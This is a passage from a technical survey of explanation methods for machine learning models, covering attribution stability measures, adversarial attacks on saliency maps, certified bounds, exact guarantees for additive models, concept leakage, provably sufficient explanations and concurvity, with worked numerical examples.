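A constant explanation would get a perfect score of 0 on both measures above, even though it is uninformative. Yeh and colleagues add that some sensitivity may be appropriate, either because the model is sensitive or because the explanation gives the model's slopes, which can change faster than its outputs.

Below the corner at x1 = 1, a small increase in x1 raises the output, and above it the same increase has no effect. An explanation meant to predict the effect of a small change has to differ between the two sides, so the gradient should jump. The contribution should stay almost the same, because removing x1 altogether lowers the output by 1.98 on one side and by 2 on the other.

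Instability is evidence against an explanation only when what the explanation describes hasn't changed much. Yeh and colleagues prove a version of this claim. If an explanation is much more sensitive than the function, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby. For example, using the gradient to predict the effect of removing x1 gives a fall of 1.98 at x1 = 0.99, which is exactly right, but a fall of 0 at x1 = 1.01, where the true fall is 2. Because the true effects are nearly equal, two such different predictions can't both be right.

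Here smoothing can improve both stability and faithfulness. SmoothGrad with σ = 1 predicts a fall of about 1 on both sides of the corner. It is no longer exactly right anywhere, but its average squared error is about 1, compared with 2 for the gradient. Yeh and colleagues prove that smoothing lowers infidelity under certain conditions, mainly that the explanation varies much more than the function does.

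In their experiments on handwritten digits, SmoothGrad cut the gradient's sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet photographs, with the gradients multiplied by the input, it cut sensitivity from 1.16 to 0.59 but infidelity only from 0.25 to 0.24. On CIFAR-10 it left sensitivity at 1.15. These results are compatible with the trade-off found by Ye and Farnia, whose study measured closeness to the plain gradient, which is often a poor predictor here.

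### Attacks on explanations

The bull mastiff example came from a search for unstable explanations, and an attacker can run the same kind of search. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered photographs from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 in ways people couldn't see. The network still predicted the same labels, but the explanations changed dramatically. The attacks worked on plain gradients, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and influence functions. Influence functions explain a prediction by identifying the training examples that affected it most, so the problem isn't limited to pixel maps.

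*Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) explains the attack geometrically. Photographs often lie close to a decision boundary, where the network's label changes. An ordinary adversarial attack pushes a photograph across the boundary, whereas an attack on the explanation moves it along the boundary's contour, which keeps the label the same but changes the direction of the gradient.

The distance function from earlier, f(x1, x2) = √(x1² + x2²), is an example. Its contours are circles around the origin, so moving from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01) leaves the output at 0.01. But the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which shifts all the importance from x1 to x2. The gradient's change per unit of input change is again 100.

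For a small alteration δ of any smooth model, two approximations describe what happens:

change in output ≈ ∇f(x)·δ

change in gradient ≈ H·δ

H is the Hessian, the table of how fast each slope changes as each feature moves. An attacker looks for a δ that changes the slopes a lot but keeps the change in the output near zero. With two features, only one line of directions leaves the output unchanged. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 features, so the attacker has far more such directions to choose from and needs only one in which the slopes change quickly. Ghorbani and colleagues use the geometry of the Hessian to explain why fragility is a general problem for these methods.

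The attacks are therefore evidence about the model as well as the method. After an attack on gradient saliency, the new map still gives the model's true slopes at the altered photograph, and those slopes really do differ that much from the slopes at the original. But the attack shows that the map shouldn't be read as a list of the things in the picture that the network relied on. If removing the dog's face would have the same effect on both versions of the photograph, an explanation of that effect should be the same for both.

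Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't depends on what the explanation is for. They imagine an image classifier that uses the object and, for some inputs, background noise. An explanation for debugging the classifier should include the noise, but one for understanding the underlying phenomenon should include only what the classifier uses consistently, so it may have to be more stable than the model. This seems right, but the second kind of explanation describes the model's typical behaviour around an input, and its users should know that it leaves things out.

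### Dividing by the change in the model's behaviour

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, object that the local Lipschitz estimate assumes a model behaves in the same way on similar inputs. (The first author is not the Agarwal of the neural additive model.) Two similar inputs can get the same label after activating quite different parts of a network, and then a good explanation should differ between them. They propose three measures with the same numerator, the relative change in the explanation:

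relative stability = largest value of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / D

The division by φ(x) applies to each feature's score separately, and x′ must get the same label as x. The denominator D can be any of the following:

- the relative change in the input, ‖(x − x′) / x‖
- the relative change in the network's internal representation, such as the outputs of a hidden layer
- the change in the logits, ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

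A small minimum value for D prevents division by zero. Despite the name, higher values mean *less* stable explanations.

When x1 goes from 0.99 to 1.01, the gradient's score changes by 100% and the input changes by about 2%, so the gradient's relative input stability is 49.5. It is 0.5 for the contribution and 0.78 for SmoothGrad. By this measure the contribution is more stable than SmoothGrad, whereas by the plain ratio it was less stable. Recording x1 in hundredths no longer changes the results.

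Dividing by the change in the output gives similar numbers here, but not on the flat part of the curve. From 1.01 to 1.03, the output, the gradient and the contribution stay the same, while SmoothGrad's score drops from 0.992 to 0.976. Dividing that drop by the zero change in output is undefined, and dividing it by the minimum value for D gives a very large number. This measure penalises an explanation that varies when the output doesn't. It would also penalise the gradient of the distance function for changing direction as the input moves around the circle, even though the function's slopes do change. This is a reason to look at the internal representation too.

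These measures have a weakness, because relative change is undefined when the starting score is 0. This happens to the gradient when the input goes from 1.01 back to 0.99.

Agarwal and colleagues compared six attribution methods and a control that assigned random scores on credit, COMPAS and income data, using a logistic regression and a small neural network for each dataset. For each of 100 test inputs, they created 50 neighbours by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and kept the largest ratio. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable by the measures that divide by the change in representation or output, outperforming the others by 12.7% on average.

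### Why the OpenXAI benchmark gives a different answer

Some of the same researchers reached a nearly opposite result with the same family of measures in *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022). *OpenXAI* is a public benchmark of explanation methods, and its appendix includes stability scores for neural networks. The table shows the log scores for relative representation stability on the three datasets that the two studies share. Lower scores mean more stable explanations.

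| Method | German credit | COMPAS | Adult income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 12.77 | 12.88 | 12.03 |
| Gradient saliency | 3.06 | 3.96 | 3.98 |
| Gradient times input | 3.06 | 4.30 | 4.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.98 | 2.83 | 1.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 11.47 | 17.21 | 13.98 |
| SHAP | 11.77 | 10.39 | 12.01 |
| LIME | 11.73 | 15.13 | 9.67 |

SmoothGrad is slightly better than random scores on one dataset and worse on the other two. Plain gradients are thousands of times more stable.

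OpenXAI gets the direction of the scores wrong in one main-text table, which gives results for logistic regression on the German credit data. It treats the values closest to zero as the best and marks SHAP's −0.230 as the winner for input stability. But a ratio of lengths can't be negative, so these numbers must be logarithms too, and the most negative one, SmoothGrad's −4.780, is the best. With this correction, the table fits the earlier finding in favour of SmoothGrad, but the appendix tables don't.

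The disagreement most likely comes from the size of the test's changes. The appendix describes neighbours made by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001, 5,000 times smaller than in the earlier study. SmoothGrad is itself random, so two runs on the *same* input give slightly different scores.

In the small example at x1 = 1 with σ = 1, the slope at each noisy copy is 2 or 0 with equal probability. The average over 500 copies, the number OpenXAI uses, typically differs by about 0.06 from one run to the next. Dividing this difference by an input change of 0.05 adds about 1.3 to the ratio, which is comparable to the true value of 0.8, while dividing it by a change of 0.00001 adds about 6,000.

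The rest of the table supports this explanation. SmoothGrad, SHAP and LIME draw random samples and score near the control or worse, while the three methods that don't draw samples score far better. The control's own scores also fit. Fresh random scores change by roughly their own size every time, which is a relative change of about 1. Dividing this by 0.00001 gives about 100,000, and the natural logarithm of 100,000 is 11.5.

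OpenXAI fixes the random seed, but that helps only if neighbouring inputs get the same noise. A fixed seed doesn't ensure this when a program explains many inputs in one batch. Sampling noise can't explain why SmoothGrad does much worse than random scores on COMPAS. OpenXAI divides by the length of the whole explanation, so a few inputs with explanations close to zero may dominate the average.

The two studies probably measure different things. If a person's measurements vary by a few percent, the larger changes are the relevant ones, and SmoothGrad does well on those. The OpenXAI scores show that repeated runs of a sampling method differ, but using more copies or reusing the same noise can reduce that difference.

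### Stability when the model changes

Measuring retraining stability requires training several models. In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) split the training data into k equal parts and train k networks, each on all the parts except one. They check that the networks are about equally accurate. For each image, they compare the explanation from the network trained without it with the explanations from the networks trained on it. If an explanation depends on the network having memorised the image, the explanations will differ.

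They sort the resulting distances into two groups. One contains the cases where both networks classified the image correctly, and the other contains the cases where exactly one did. Their first measure, mean generalizability, uses only the cases where both were correct:

MeGe = 1 / (1 + average distance between the explanations)

A value of 1 means the explanations were identical. In the earlier example where retraining moved the small model's corner from 1 to 1.2, the two gradients at x1 = 1.1 are 2 apart, which gives a MeGe of 0.33. The contributions are 0.2 apart, which gives a MeGe of 0.83.

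At x1 = 3 the order is reversed. Both gradients are 0, which gives a perfect MeGe of 1, while the contributions are 2 and 2.4, which gives 0.71. The gradient scores better only because it doesn't reflect the difference between the models in how much x1 adds.

A constant explanation would also get a perfect MeGe. The other measure, relative consistency (ReCo), guards against this. It scores how cleanly the best distance threshold separates pairs of explanations where both networks are right from pairs where one is wrong. Explanations do well if they are similar in the first group and different in the second. If the explanation is constant, every distance is zero and no threshold can separate the groups. ReCo also penalises the fault that Rudin saw in saliency maps, where nearly the same map accompanies two contradictory classifications.

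Fel and colleagues argue that faithfulness measures aren't enough for trust, because an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a network that predicts at random. They also found that 1-Lipschitz networks, whose outputs can't change by more than the input does, had higher MeGe and ReCo than ordinary networks of similar accuracy.

An attacker who controls a model can also fine-tune it until its saliency maps change dramatically while its accuracy hardly falls. In additive models, concurvity can make explanations differ between training runs even without an attacker.

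### Certified bounds

A search for the worst neighbour can prove that an explanation is unstable, but it can't prove that one is stable, because the search may have missed something. A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee that covers every neighbour. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives one for SmoothGrad:

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ G / (2σ) · ‖x − x′‖

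where G is the size of the model's largest gradient. More noise gives a stronger guarantee, and the number of features doesn't matter. For the x1 component, G is 2, so with σ = 1 the ratio can't exceed 1, and the largest actual ratio is about 0.8.

However, the constant seems too small for functions whose slope changes sign. The slope of |x| jumps from −1 to 1, so G is 1 and the bound is 0.5/σ, but SmoothGrad's ratio at the corner is about 0.8/σ. Doubling the bound to G/σ covers this case. The guarantee also covers only the exact average over all possible noise, so it doesn't rule out the differences between runs that probably affected SmoothGrad in OpenXAI.

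*Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) proves a bound for a method called EVA. Verified perturbation analysis calculates limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs, where other methods only sample points from it. If the network's outputs change by at most L per unit of input, and EVA examines a region of radius ε, then moving the input by up to r changes the explanation by at most

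4L(ε + r)

For L = 2, ε = 0.1 and r = 0.02, the bound is 0.96. When r is almost zero, the bound is still 0.8, so it doesn't guarantee that a tiny change in the input has only a tiny effect on the explanation. It is most useful for networks with a small L, such as the 1-Lipschitz networks that did well under retraining.

Few ordinary networks have a small L everywhere. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) relates the stability of explanations to the probability that a model's output changes slowly between two nearby inputs. A guarantee that holds for most pairs of inputs could reassure a lender whose applicants report slightly different incomes, but it gives less protection against an attacker, who can search for the pairs where it fails.

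## What does an exact additive decomposition guarantee?

A certified bound limits how much an explanation can change when the input changes. A simpler guarantee, this one about faithfulness, holds if each component of a model depends on only one feature. Replacing a feature with its baseline value then changes the logit by exactly that feature's contribution, regardless of the other features' values.

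The proof takes one line. Write the logit as f(x) = β0 + f1(x1) + … + fD(xD), and let b be the baseline. Replacing xi with bi leaves the constant and all the other components as they were, so they cancel:

f(x) − f(x with xi replaced by bi) = fi(xi) − fi(bi)

The right-hand side is feature i's contribution by definition, and it depends on no other feature. Removing several features at once changes the logit by the sum of their contributions, because the other terms cancel in the same way. In the example f(x1, x2) = 2·min(x1, 1) − x2², removing x1 = 3 lowers the logit by 2 whether x2 is 0, 1 or 50.

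If the effect of replacing a feature with its baseline never depends on the other features, the model f must be additive. Replacing the features of an input x one at a time eventually gives the baseline input b. Each replacement changes the output by an amount that depends only on that feature, so f(x) equals f(b) plus a sum of single-feature terms, which is an additive function.

The guarantee also reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Removing a feature can create a combination that never occurs in the data, such as an adult's height with a newborn's weight, but no component of an additive model depends on the combination. Each value only has to lie in a range with enough training data to fit that feature's curve.

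Some post-hoc methods give the same numbers for these models. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a feature's SHAP score in an additive model is its component's value minus the component's average over the baseline data. If the baseline is a single point, this is the contribution. Running SHAP on the logit of an additive model therefore gives no information beyond what the curves already show.

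### From logits to probabilities

The guarantee doesn't hold after applying the logistic function. Suppose the small example is a classifier, so its output of 1 at (3, 1) is a logit.

| Features removed | Logit | Probability | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.731 | |
| x1 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.462 |
| x2 | 2 | 0.881 | −0.150 |
| Both | 0 | 0.500 | 0.231 |

The two single removals add up to a fall of 0.312, but removing both features lowers the probability by only 0.231. The effect of x1 now depends on x2: removing x1 lowers the probability by 0.462 if x2 is still present and by 0.381 if x2 has already been removed. Shapley values average each feature's effect over the two removal orders, giving 0.421 for x1 and −0.190 for x2. These add up to 0.231, but neither is the effect of any possible removal.

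The effect of x1 can still be stated exactly in terms of odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. Removing x1 divides the odds by e², or about 7.4, for every value of x2. The features interact more strongly if the model outputs only a decision, with yes for any logit of at least 0. In that case, removing x1 changes the decision from yes to no, and removing x2 as well changes it back.

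### Coefficients that depend on the input

The terms of a self-explaining neural network can also add up exactly to its output without being the contributions of its inputs. For example, f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 outputs 6 at (2, 3). Each term is an input multiplied by its coefficient, so the coefficients (x2, 0) give the attributions (6, 0), (0, x1) give (0, 6), and (x2/2, x1/2) give (3, 3). All three decompositions are exact for every input.

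In this example, no pair of scores that sums to the output also gives the effect of removing each input. With a baseline of zero, removing x1 or x2 alone lowers the output by 6, and removing both also lowers it by 6. Scores that match the single removals must be (6, 6), which add up to 12 rather than 6.

The gradient penalty of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola doesn't resolve this case. The gradient at (2, 3) is (3, 2), and using it as the coefficients gives terms of 6 and 6, which sum to twice the output. An interaction term would assign the output of 6 to the pair, but a user who wants one number per feature would still have to divide it.

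### Concept leakage

Some additive models sum over concepts that a network has inferred, rather than features that someone measured. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts named concepts, such as black wings, from a photograph, and then predicts the bird's species from those concepts. If the second step is a weighted sum, the guarantee holds for that step, so setting a concept's activation to its baseline changes the logit by exactly the concept's contribution. But the activation may carry information unrelated to the concept's name, a problem called concept leakage. The contribution is then still correct for the activation, but the name misdescribes what the activation represents.

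In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) produced an extreme case. They trained one network to estimate the probabilities that a handwritten digit is a 4 and that it is a 5, then trained a second network to decide from those two probabilities alone whether the digit is odd or even. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct answer for both concepts was always no. The second network should therefore have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. Some digits look more like a 4 than others do, so the two probabilities contain information about a digit's shape, which helps predict whether it is odd. The first network had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so joint training can't be the cause.

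The leak is worse when an important concept is missing. In another test, the label was whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Two yes-or-no answers allow an AUC of at most 0.875, but this model reached 0.999 because training had encoded information about the third quantity in the activations of the two concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that one concept looked more important in the trained model than it was in the true rule.

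*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives a formula for the amount of leakage:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the label, c the yes-or-no concepts, ĉ the concept probabilities, and H the remaining uncertainty about the label. In the digit test, c is always "no, no" and leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether the digit is odd. Any reduction in that uncertainty from ĉ is leakage.

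These quantities are hard to estimate, so researchers also use indirect tests. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts least correlated with the label and checks whether the learned versions predict the label better than the true concepts do. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should do no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. The label-free concept bottleneck model, which doesn't need human concept annotations, leaked strongly because its last layer recovers the class from the continuous activations.

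Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defends leakage on the grounds that real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. If a model has to recognise reptiles and has no concept for scales, it must either leak or make mistakes. A model that leaks can still respond well when a user corrects its concepts, if training rewards good predictions after such corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that if the list is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions.

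This is a good reason to build leaky models, but it doesn't make their explanations right. If an activation called "four legs" also encodes scales, its contribution is misleading about legs, however well the model responds to corrections. In a model without leakage, a missing concept causes visible errors, but leakage hides the gap by putting the missing information under another concept's name. It would be better to collect the unnamed information in a separate term. Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding a spare variable for the missing concept, but it didn't consistently capture that concept and sometimes contained information about the named ones.

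### What a contribution doesn't reveal

Even a correctly labeled contribution describes only one change, from the actual value to the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reveals little about other changes. Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions.

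Suppose a user wants to know whether the model behaves in a certain way near x, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output, and has a rule for deciding this from the scores. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it detects the behaviour when it is there, and its specificity is the probability that it correctly reports the behaviour's absence, in both cases for the least favourable model. The theorem is

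specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule can improve on guessing. The theorem requires a model class flexible enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, and neural networks qualify.

The small example shows why. Here are four possible curves for x1, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 3.

| Curve for x1 | Contribution at 3 | Effect of raising x1 to 3.5 |
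|---|---|---|
| 2·min(x1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| A straight line with slope 2/3 | 2 | +0.33 |
| Rises to 4 at x1 = 1, then falls by 1 per unit | 2 | −0.5 |
| Always 2 | 0 | 0 |

The first three curves have the same contribution but behave differently near 3. The first and last have different contributions even though they are identical near 3. Bilodeau and colleagues use the same idea in their proof. They leave a curve unchanged near the input and bend it elsewhere until the score takes any value they like. The models they construct are sums of single-feature functions, so the theorem also applies to a neural additive model (NAM) if the user sees only its contributions. It doesn't apply if the user sees the curves, because the slope at 3 is then visible.

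Because a result about the least favourable model might not matter much in practice, they also tested networks trained on real data, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, mostly for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method beat chance on images.

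These questions suit gradients, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects sensitivity correctly if the change is small enough. Questions about removing a feature would probably have favoured the other methods. The results on images are more worrying, because even the local methods failed on a local question about a single pixel.

They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on many changed inputs. Suppose someone wants to know whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and the output can't change faster than the input. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, because the features might matter only in combination. With an additive model, one could check each feature's curve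 separately, so the work would grow only in proportion to the number of features.

### Explanations with a proof

Additivity also makes provably sufficient explanations practical. A provably sufficient explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the classification, however the other features vary within a stated range. This is stricter than the sufficiency measure in ERASER, which tests only one replacement for the missing words. The set of all features is always sufficient, so the aim is to find the smallest sufficient set.

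In the small example at (3, 1), suppose each feature can vary by up to 0.5 and any output of at least 0 counts as yes. The curve for x1 is flat between 2.5 and 3.5, so changing x1 can't lower the output. But raising x2 to 1.5 lowers the output by 1.25, from 1 to −0.25, and changes the class. The smallest sufficient explanation is therefore x2 alone, even though x1 has the larger contribution and x2 counts against a yes. A lender couldn't use this explanation as a list of reasons for approval, but it identifies the value that must stay fixed to guarantee a yes.

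For a NAM with a positive classification, define the possible drop of a feature as

di = fi(xi) − (lowest value of fi within the allowed range)

The components don't share features, so they can all reach their worst cases at the same time. A set of features is therefore sufficient exactly when the drops of all the other features add up to no more than f(x). Fixing the features with the largest drops first gives the smallest such set. In a general network, the worst case for one feature depends on the others, and a search may have to consider all 2ⁿ subsets of the n features.

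*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an algorithm. Each component is a neural network, so its minimum is hard to calculate exactly. The algorithm instead narrows it down with a verifier, a program that can prove that a network's output stays above some number over a whole range of inputs. The algorithm starts with a lower and an upper limit for each component's minimum, uses the verifier to check whether the component always stays above the midpoint, and discards half the interval. It repeats this for all components in parallel until the intervals for different features no longer overlap, which is enough to sort the features by their drops.

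The last step finds how many features at the top of the list must stay fixed. The algorithm first tests whether fixing the top half is sufficient. If it is, no more than half the features are needed. Otherwise, the algorithm tests a larger number. Each test halves the remaining possibilities, so 32 features need only five tests of the whole model.

They compared this with the usual greedy method, which starts with all the features fixed and frees them one at a time whenever the verifier allows it. No other feature can be freed from the resulting explanation, but a smaller explanation may exist. Suppose three features have drops of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and f(x) is 1. Starting with the third feature uses up the whole margin and leaves two features in the explanation, while freeing the other two instead leaves only one.

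| Dataset | Average size: new method | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, ordered by sensitivity | Average seconds, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 16.6 | 16.3 | 36, 635, 637 |
| Credit | 3.8 | 12.4 | 3.8 | 133, 474, 408 |
| HELOC (home-equity loans) | 5.6 | 15.6 | 9.5 | 318, 146, 250 |

The new method's explanations were much smaller in most comparisons, though on the credit data the greedy method's were almost as small when it used a good ordering. The new method was also faster on two datasets, but on HELOC it took more than twice as long as the simplest alternative. This may be because some features have similar drops, and the algorithm has to keep narrowing the intervals until it can separate them.

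A program draws a NAM's curves by evaluating each component at many points. Bassan and colleagues tested whether such sampling could replace the verifier, using 1,000 evenly spaced samples for each query. Sampling was far faster, at 5 to 7 seconds, and gave smaller explanations, but the verifier confirmed only 31% of them as sufficient on the credit data and 25% on HELOC. Sampling can miss a narrow dip in a curve but never finds a value below the true minimum, so its errors all make the features look safer than they are.

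This result shows why a plot shouldn't be treated as a proof, but it probably makes reading plots look riskier than it is. Sampling also replaced the final check on the whole model, and 1,000 points cover the combinations of several features much more thinly than they cover a single curve. Adding up the lowest points of the sampled curves might have worked better.

### How hard is an additive model to explain?

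The algorithm needs few calls to the verifier, but each call can be slow in the worst case. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) showed how the difficulty depends on the explanation, the components and the inputs. In the table, "fast" means the time grows no faster than some power of the model's size. "Hard" means no fast method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. "Harder" tasks would probably have no fast method even if the hard ones could be solved instantly.

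| Task | Additive, few possible values per feature | Additive, continuous features, spline components | Additive, continuous features, neural components | Unrestricted network, continuous features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set is sufficient | Fast | Fast | Hard | Hard |
| Find the smallest sufficient set | Fast | Fast | Hard | Harder |
| Find the fewest features that could change the class | Fast | Fast | Hard | Hard |
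| Shapley values, numerical output | Fast | Fast | Harder | Harder |
| Shapley values, yes-or-no output | Harder | Harder | Harder | Harder |

If each feature has only a few possible values, a program can try them all on each curve. A program can also calculate the minimum of a spline directly, because a spline consists of short polynomial pieces. The minimum of a neural component can be hard to find even though the component has only one input. The binary digits of that input can stand for the answers to many yes-or-no questions, so the component can encode a logic puzzle. A trained component is unlikely to look like that, so these results don't mean that typical NAMs are hard to explain.

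The last two rows again concern the problem with probabilities. Shapley values are easy to calculate for a plain sum because each feature's score depends only on its own component. If a threshold is applied to the sum, one feature's effect depends on how close the others bring the total to the threshold, so the calculation must account for combinations of those other features.

Some of these difficulties have practical workarounds. Many additive models already sort continuous features into a limited number of bins, which moves them to the first column. Rounding the model's coefficients to low precision as well makes it feasible to compute even the Shapley values of a yes-or-no output.

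### What interactions do to the guarantees

The method for finding the smallest sufficient set relied on every term being able to reach its worst case at the same time. This can fail if x2 appears in two terms, because the value that lowers one term most may raise the other. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that sharing features between terms makes the problem as hard as it is for an unrestricted network, even if the number of features per term is capped at a fixed limit. The theorem establishes this for some fixed limit, but doesn't show that a limit of two is enough to make the problem this hard.

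They also found two conditions under which the problem becomes manageable again, the first being that interactions are sparse. If we link every two features that share a term, the features form connected groups. When every group is small, we can treat each one as a single component. Because the groups share no features, their worst cases can again happen together, and the algorithm finds the smallest sufficient set for the original model.

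The other condition changes what counts as an explanation. A set of fixed features is *strongly* sufficient if the class stays the same even when a free feature takes different values in different terms. For example, suppose the model is f12(x1, x2) + f23(x2, x3), with x1 and x3 fixed at 1 and x2 free to be 0 or 1. The set {x1, x3} is strongly sufficient only if the class also stays the same when x2 is 0 in f12 and 1 in f23, or the reverse.

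| Value of x2 | f12 | f23 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The sum is 1 whether x2 is 0 or 1, so fixing x1 and x3 is sufficient for a positive classification. It isn't strongly sufficient, because using x2 = 0 in the first term and x2 = 1 in the second gives −4. No real input has both values of x2, so the stricter test sometimes requires more features than necessary. But it lets us work out the worst case of each term separately, and every strongly sufficient set is also sufficient in the ordinary sense.

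Refaeli and colleagues tested both approaches on nine tabular datasets, using models with terms for pairs of features, and compared them with the same two greedy methods. With sparse interactions, their explanations were the smallest on all nine datasets. On HELOC they contained 21% of the features on average, compared with 55% and 62% for the greedy methods. They were also the fastest on seven datasets. (The paper's text mentions only one exception, California house prices, but its table shows that a greedy method was faster on the diabetes data too.)

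With all pairs allowed and the stricter definition, their method was the fastest on eight of the nine datasets but gave the smallest explanations on only four. On the COMPAS data, its explanations contained 51% of the features, compared with 40% for one of the greedy methods. The stricter definition can therefore add more features to an explanation than the search saves by finding a true minimum.

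The sparse method also has a practical limit. On a bike-sharing dataset, it found the smallest explanation for every input when terms contained up to two or three features, but finishing was much harder with four features per term and groups of up to six.

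## Why can equally accurate additive models give different explanations?

The curves of an additive model determine its output exactly, but the training data may not determine the curves. Suppose x1 is the dose of a drug, x2 is the dose written in the patient's chart, the two are always equal, and the outcome is y = 2·x1. All of these models predict y perfectly:

| Component for x1 | Component for x2 | Contributions at (1, 1) | Output at (0, 1) |
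|---|---|---|---|
| 2x1 | 0 | 2 and 0 | 0 |
| x1 | x2 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 5x1 | −3x2 | 5 and −3 | −3 |

With a baseline of (0, 0), each pair of contributions is faithful to its own model. For example, replacing x1 with 0 in the last model lowers its output by 5, from 2 to −3. But an input such as (0, 1) never occurs in the data, so we can't use prediction error to choose between the models, and retraining with another random seed can change the explanation. Post-hoc methods don't help, because gradient saliency and integrated gradients give the same numbers at (1, 1) as the contributions.

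### How effects move between components

A constant is the simplest thing that can move between curves. Centring the curves, as described earlier, prevents this by fixing their heights. It doesn't fix their slopes, so the models in the table still differ as much as before.

Those models differ because of concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, call concurvity perfect if some set of components, not all zero, satisfies

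c0 + g1(x1) + … + gD(xD) = 0

at every data point. Adding any multiple of these components to a model leaves its predictions on the data unchanged. Here x1 − x2 = 0, and adding three times this to (2x1, 0) gives (5x1, −3x2).

Real features are rarely exact copies of each other. Suppose x2 is x1 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and y has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The models' mean squared errors are then 1, 1.01 and 1.09. The first model would have the lowest error on a very large dataset but might not on a small one, where small choices in training can matter a lot. *Fast stable direct fitting and smoothness selection for Generalized Additive Models* (2007) simulated data in which one quantity was almost exactly the cube of another. An older fitting method left only a narrow range between failing to converge and smoothing the curves far too much.

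Flexible components make concurvity more likely. If x1 follows a bell curve centred on zero and x2 = |x1|, the two features have no linear correlation, and a linear model can separate their effects. A NAM can't separate them, because its component for x1 can learn the absolute value and so reproduce x2. Checking the raw features for linear correlation is therefore not enough to rule out concurvity.

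Zhang and colleagues trained NAMs on synthetic data with seven features, three of which (X1, X5 and X6) affected the target directly. X5 was almost exactly the square of X3. The average error was 0.521 with all seven features, 0.528 with only X1, X5 and X6, and 0.539 with X3 in place of X5. Noise alone would cause an error of about 0.5, and results varied by about 0.01 between seeds. So two models with nearly the same accuracy had different curves, one attributing part of the outcome to X5 and the other attributing it to X3. The second attribution also has some basis, since X3 affects the target through X5.

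Effects can also move between single-feature components and interactions. For example,

x1·x2 = (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1) + x1 + x2 − 1

At (2, 3), the left-hand side is a single interaction of 6. The right-hand side has an interaction of 2, single-feature terms of 2 and 3, and a constant of −1. Unlike the models in the table, the two sides are equal for every input, so no data could favour one form over the other.

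In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) use two yes-or-no features to show how misleading the form of an interaction can be. Although "both are yes" and "at least one is yes" look like different interactions, each equals the same pair of single-feature effects plus a constant and a multiple of "exactly one is yes". The two multiples have the same size and opposite signs.

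### Different algorithms, different curves

When several sets of curves fit about equally well, the training algorithm determines which set people see. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared additive models on ten datasets. The average AUCs of the four best algorithms were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their curves often disagreed. On the COMPAS rearrest data, a spline model (AUC 74.3%) showed a strong effect of race, while a greedy version of the explainable boosting machine (AUC 74.5%) showed almost none. The risk predicted by the spline model also rose steeply with length of stay, whereas an algorithm that penalises changes in a curve showed no effect.

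The greedy version adds each new tree to whichever feature reduces the error most, so a strong feature can absorb the effect of a weaker one that is correlated with it. The standard version takes the features in turn, which spreads the effects across more features. A flat curve for race therefore doesn't show that a model's predictions are unrelated to race. The greedy version also predicted less well for some minorities. On census income data, its loss was 5% higher than the standard version's overall and 19% higher for people in the "other" race category, a group of only 271.

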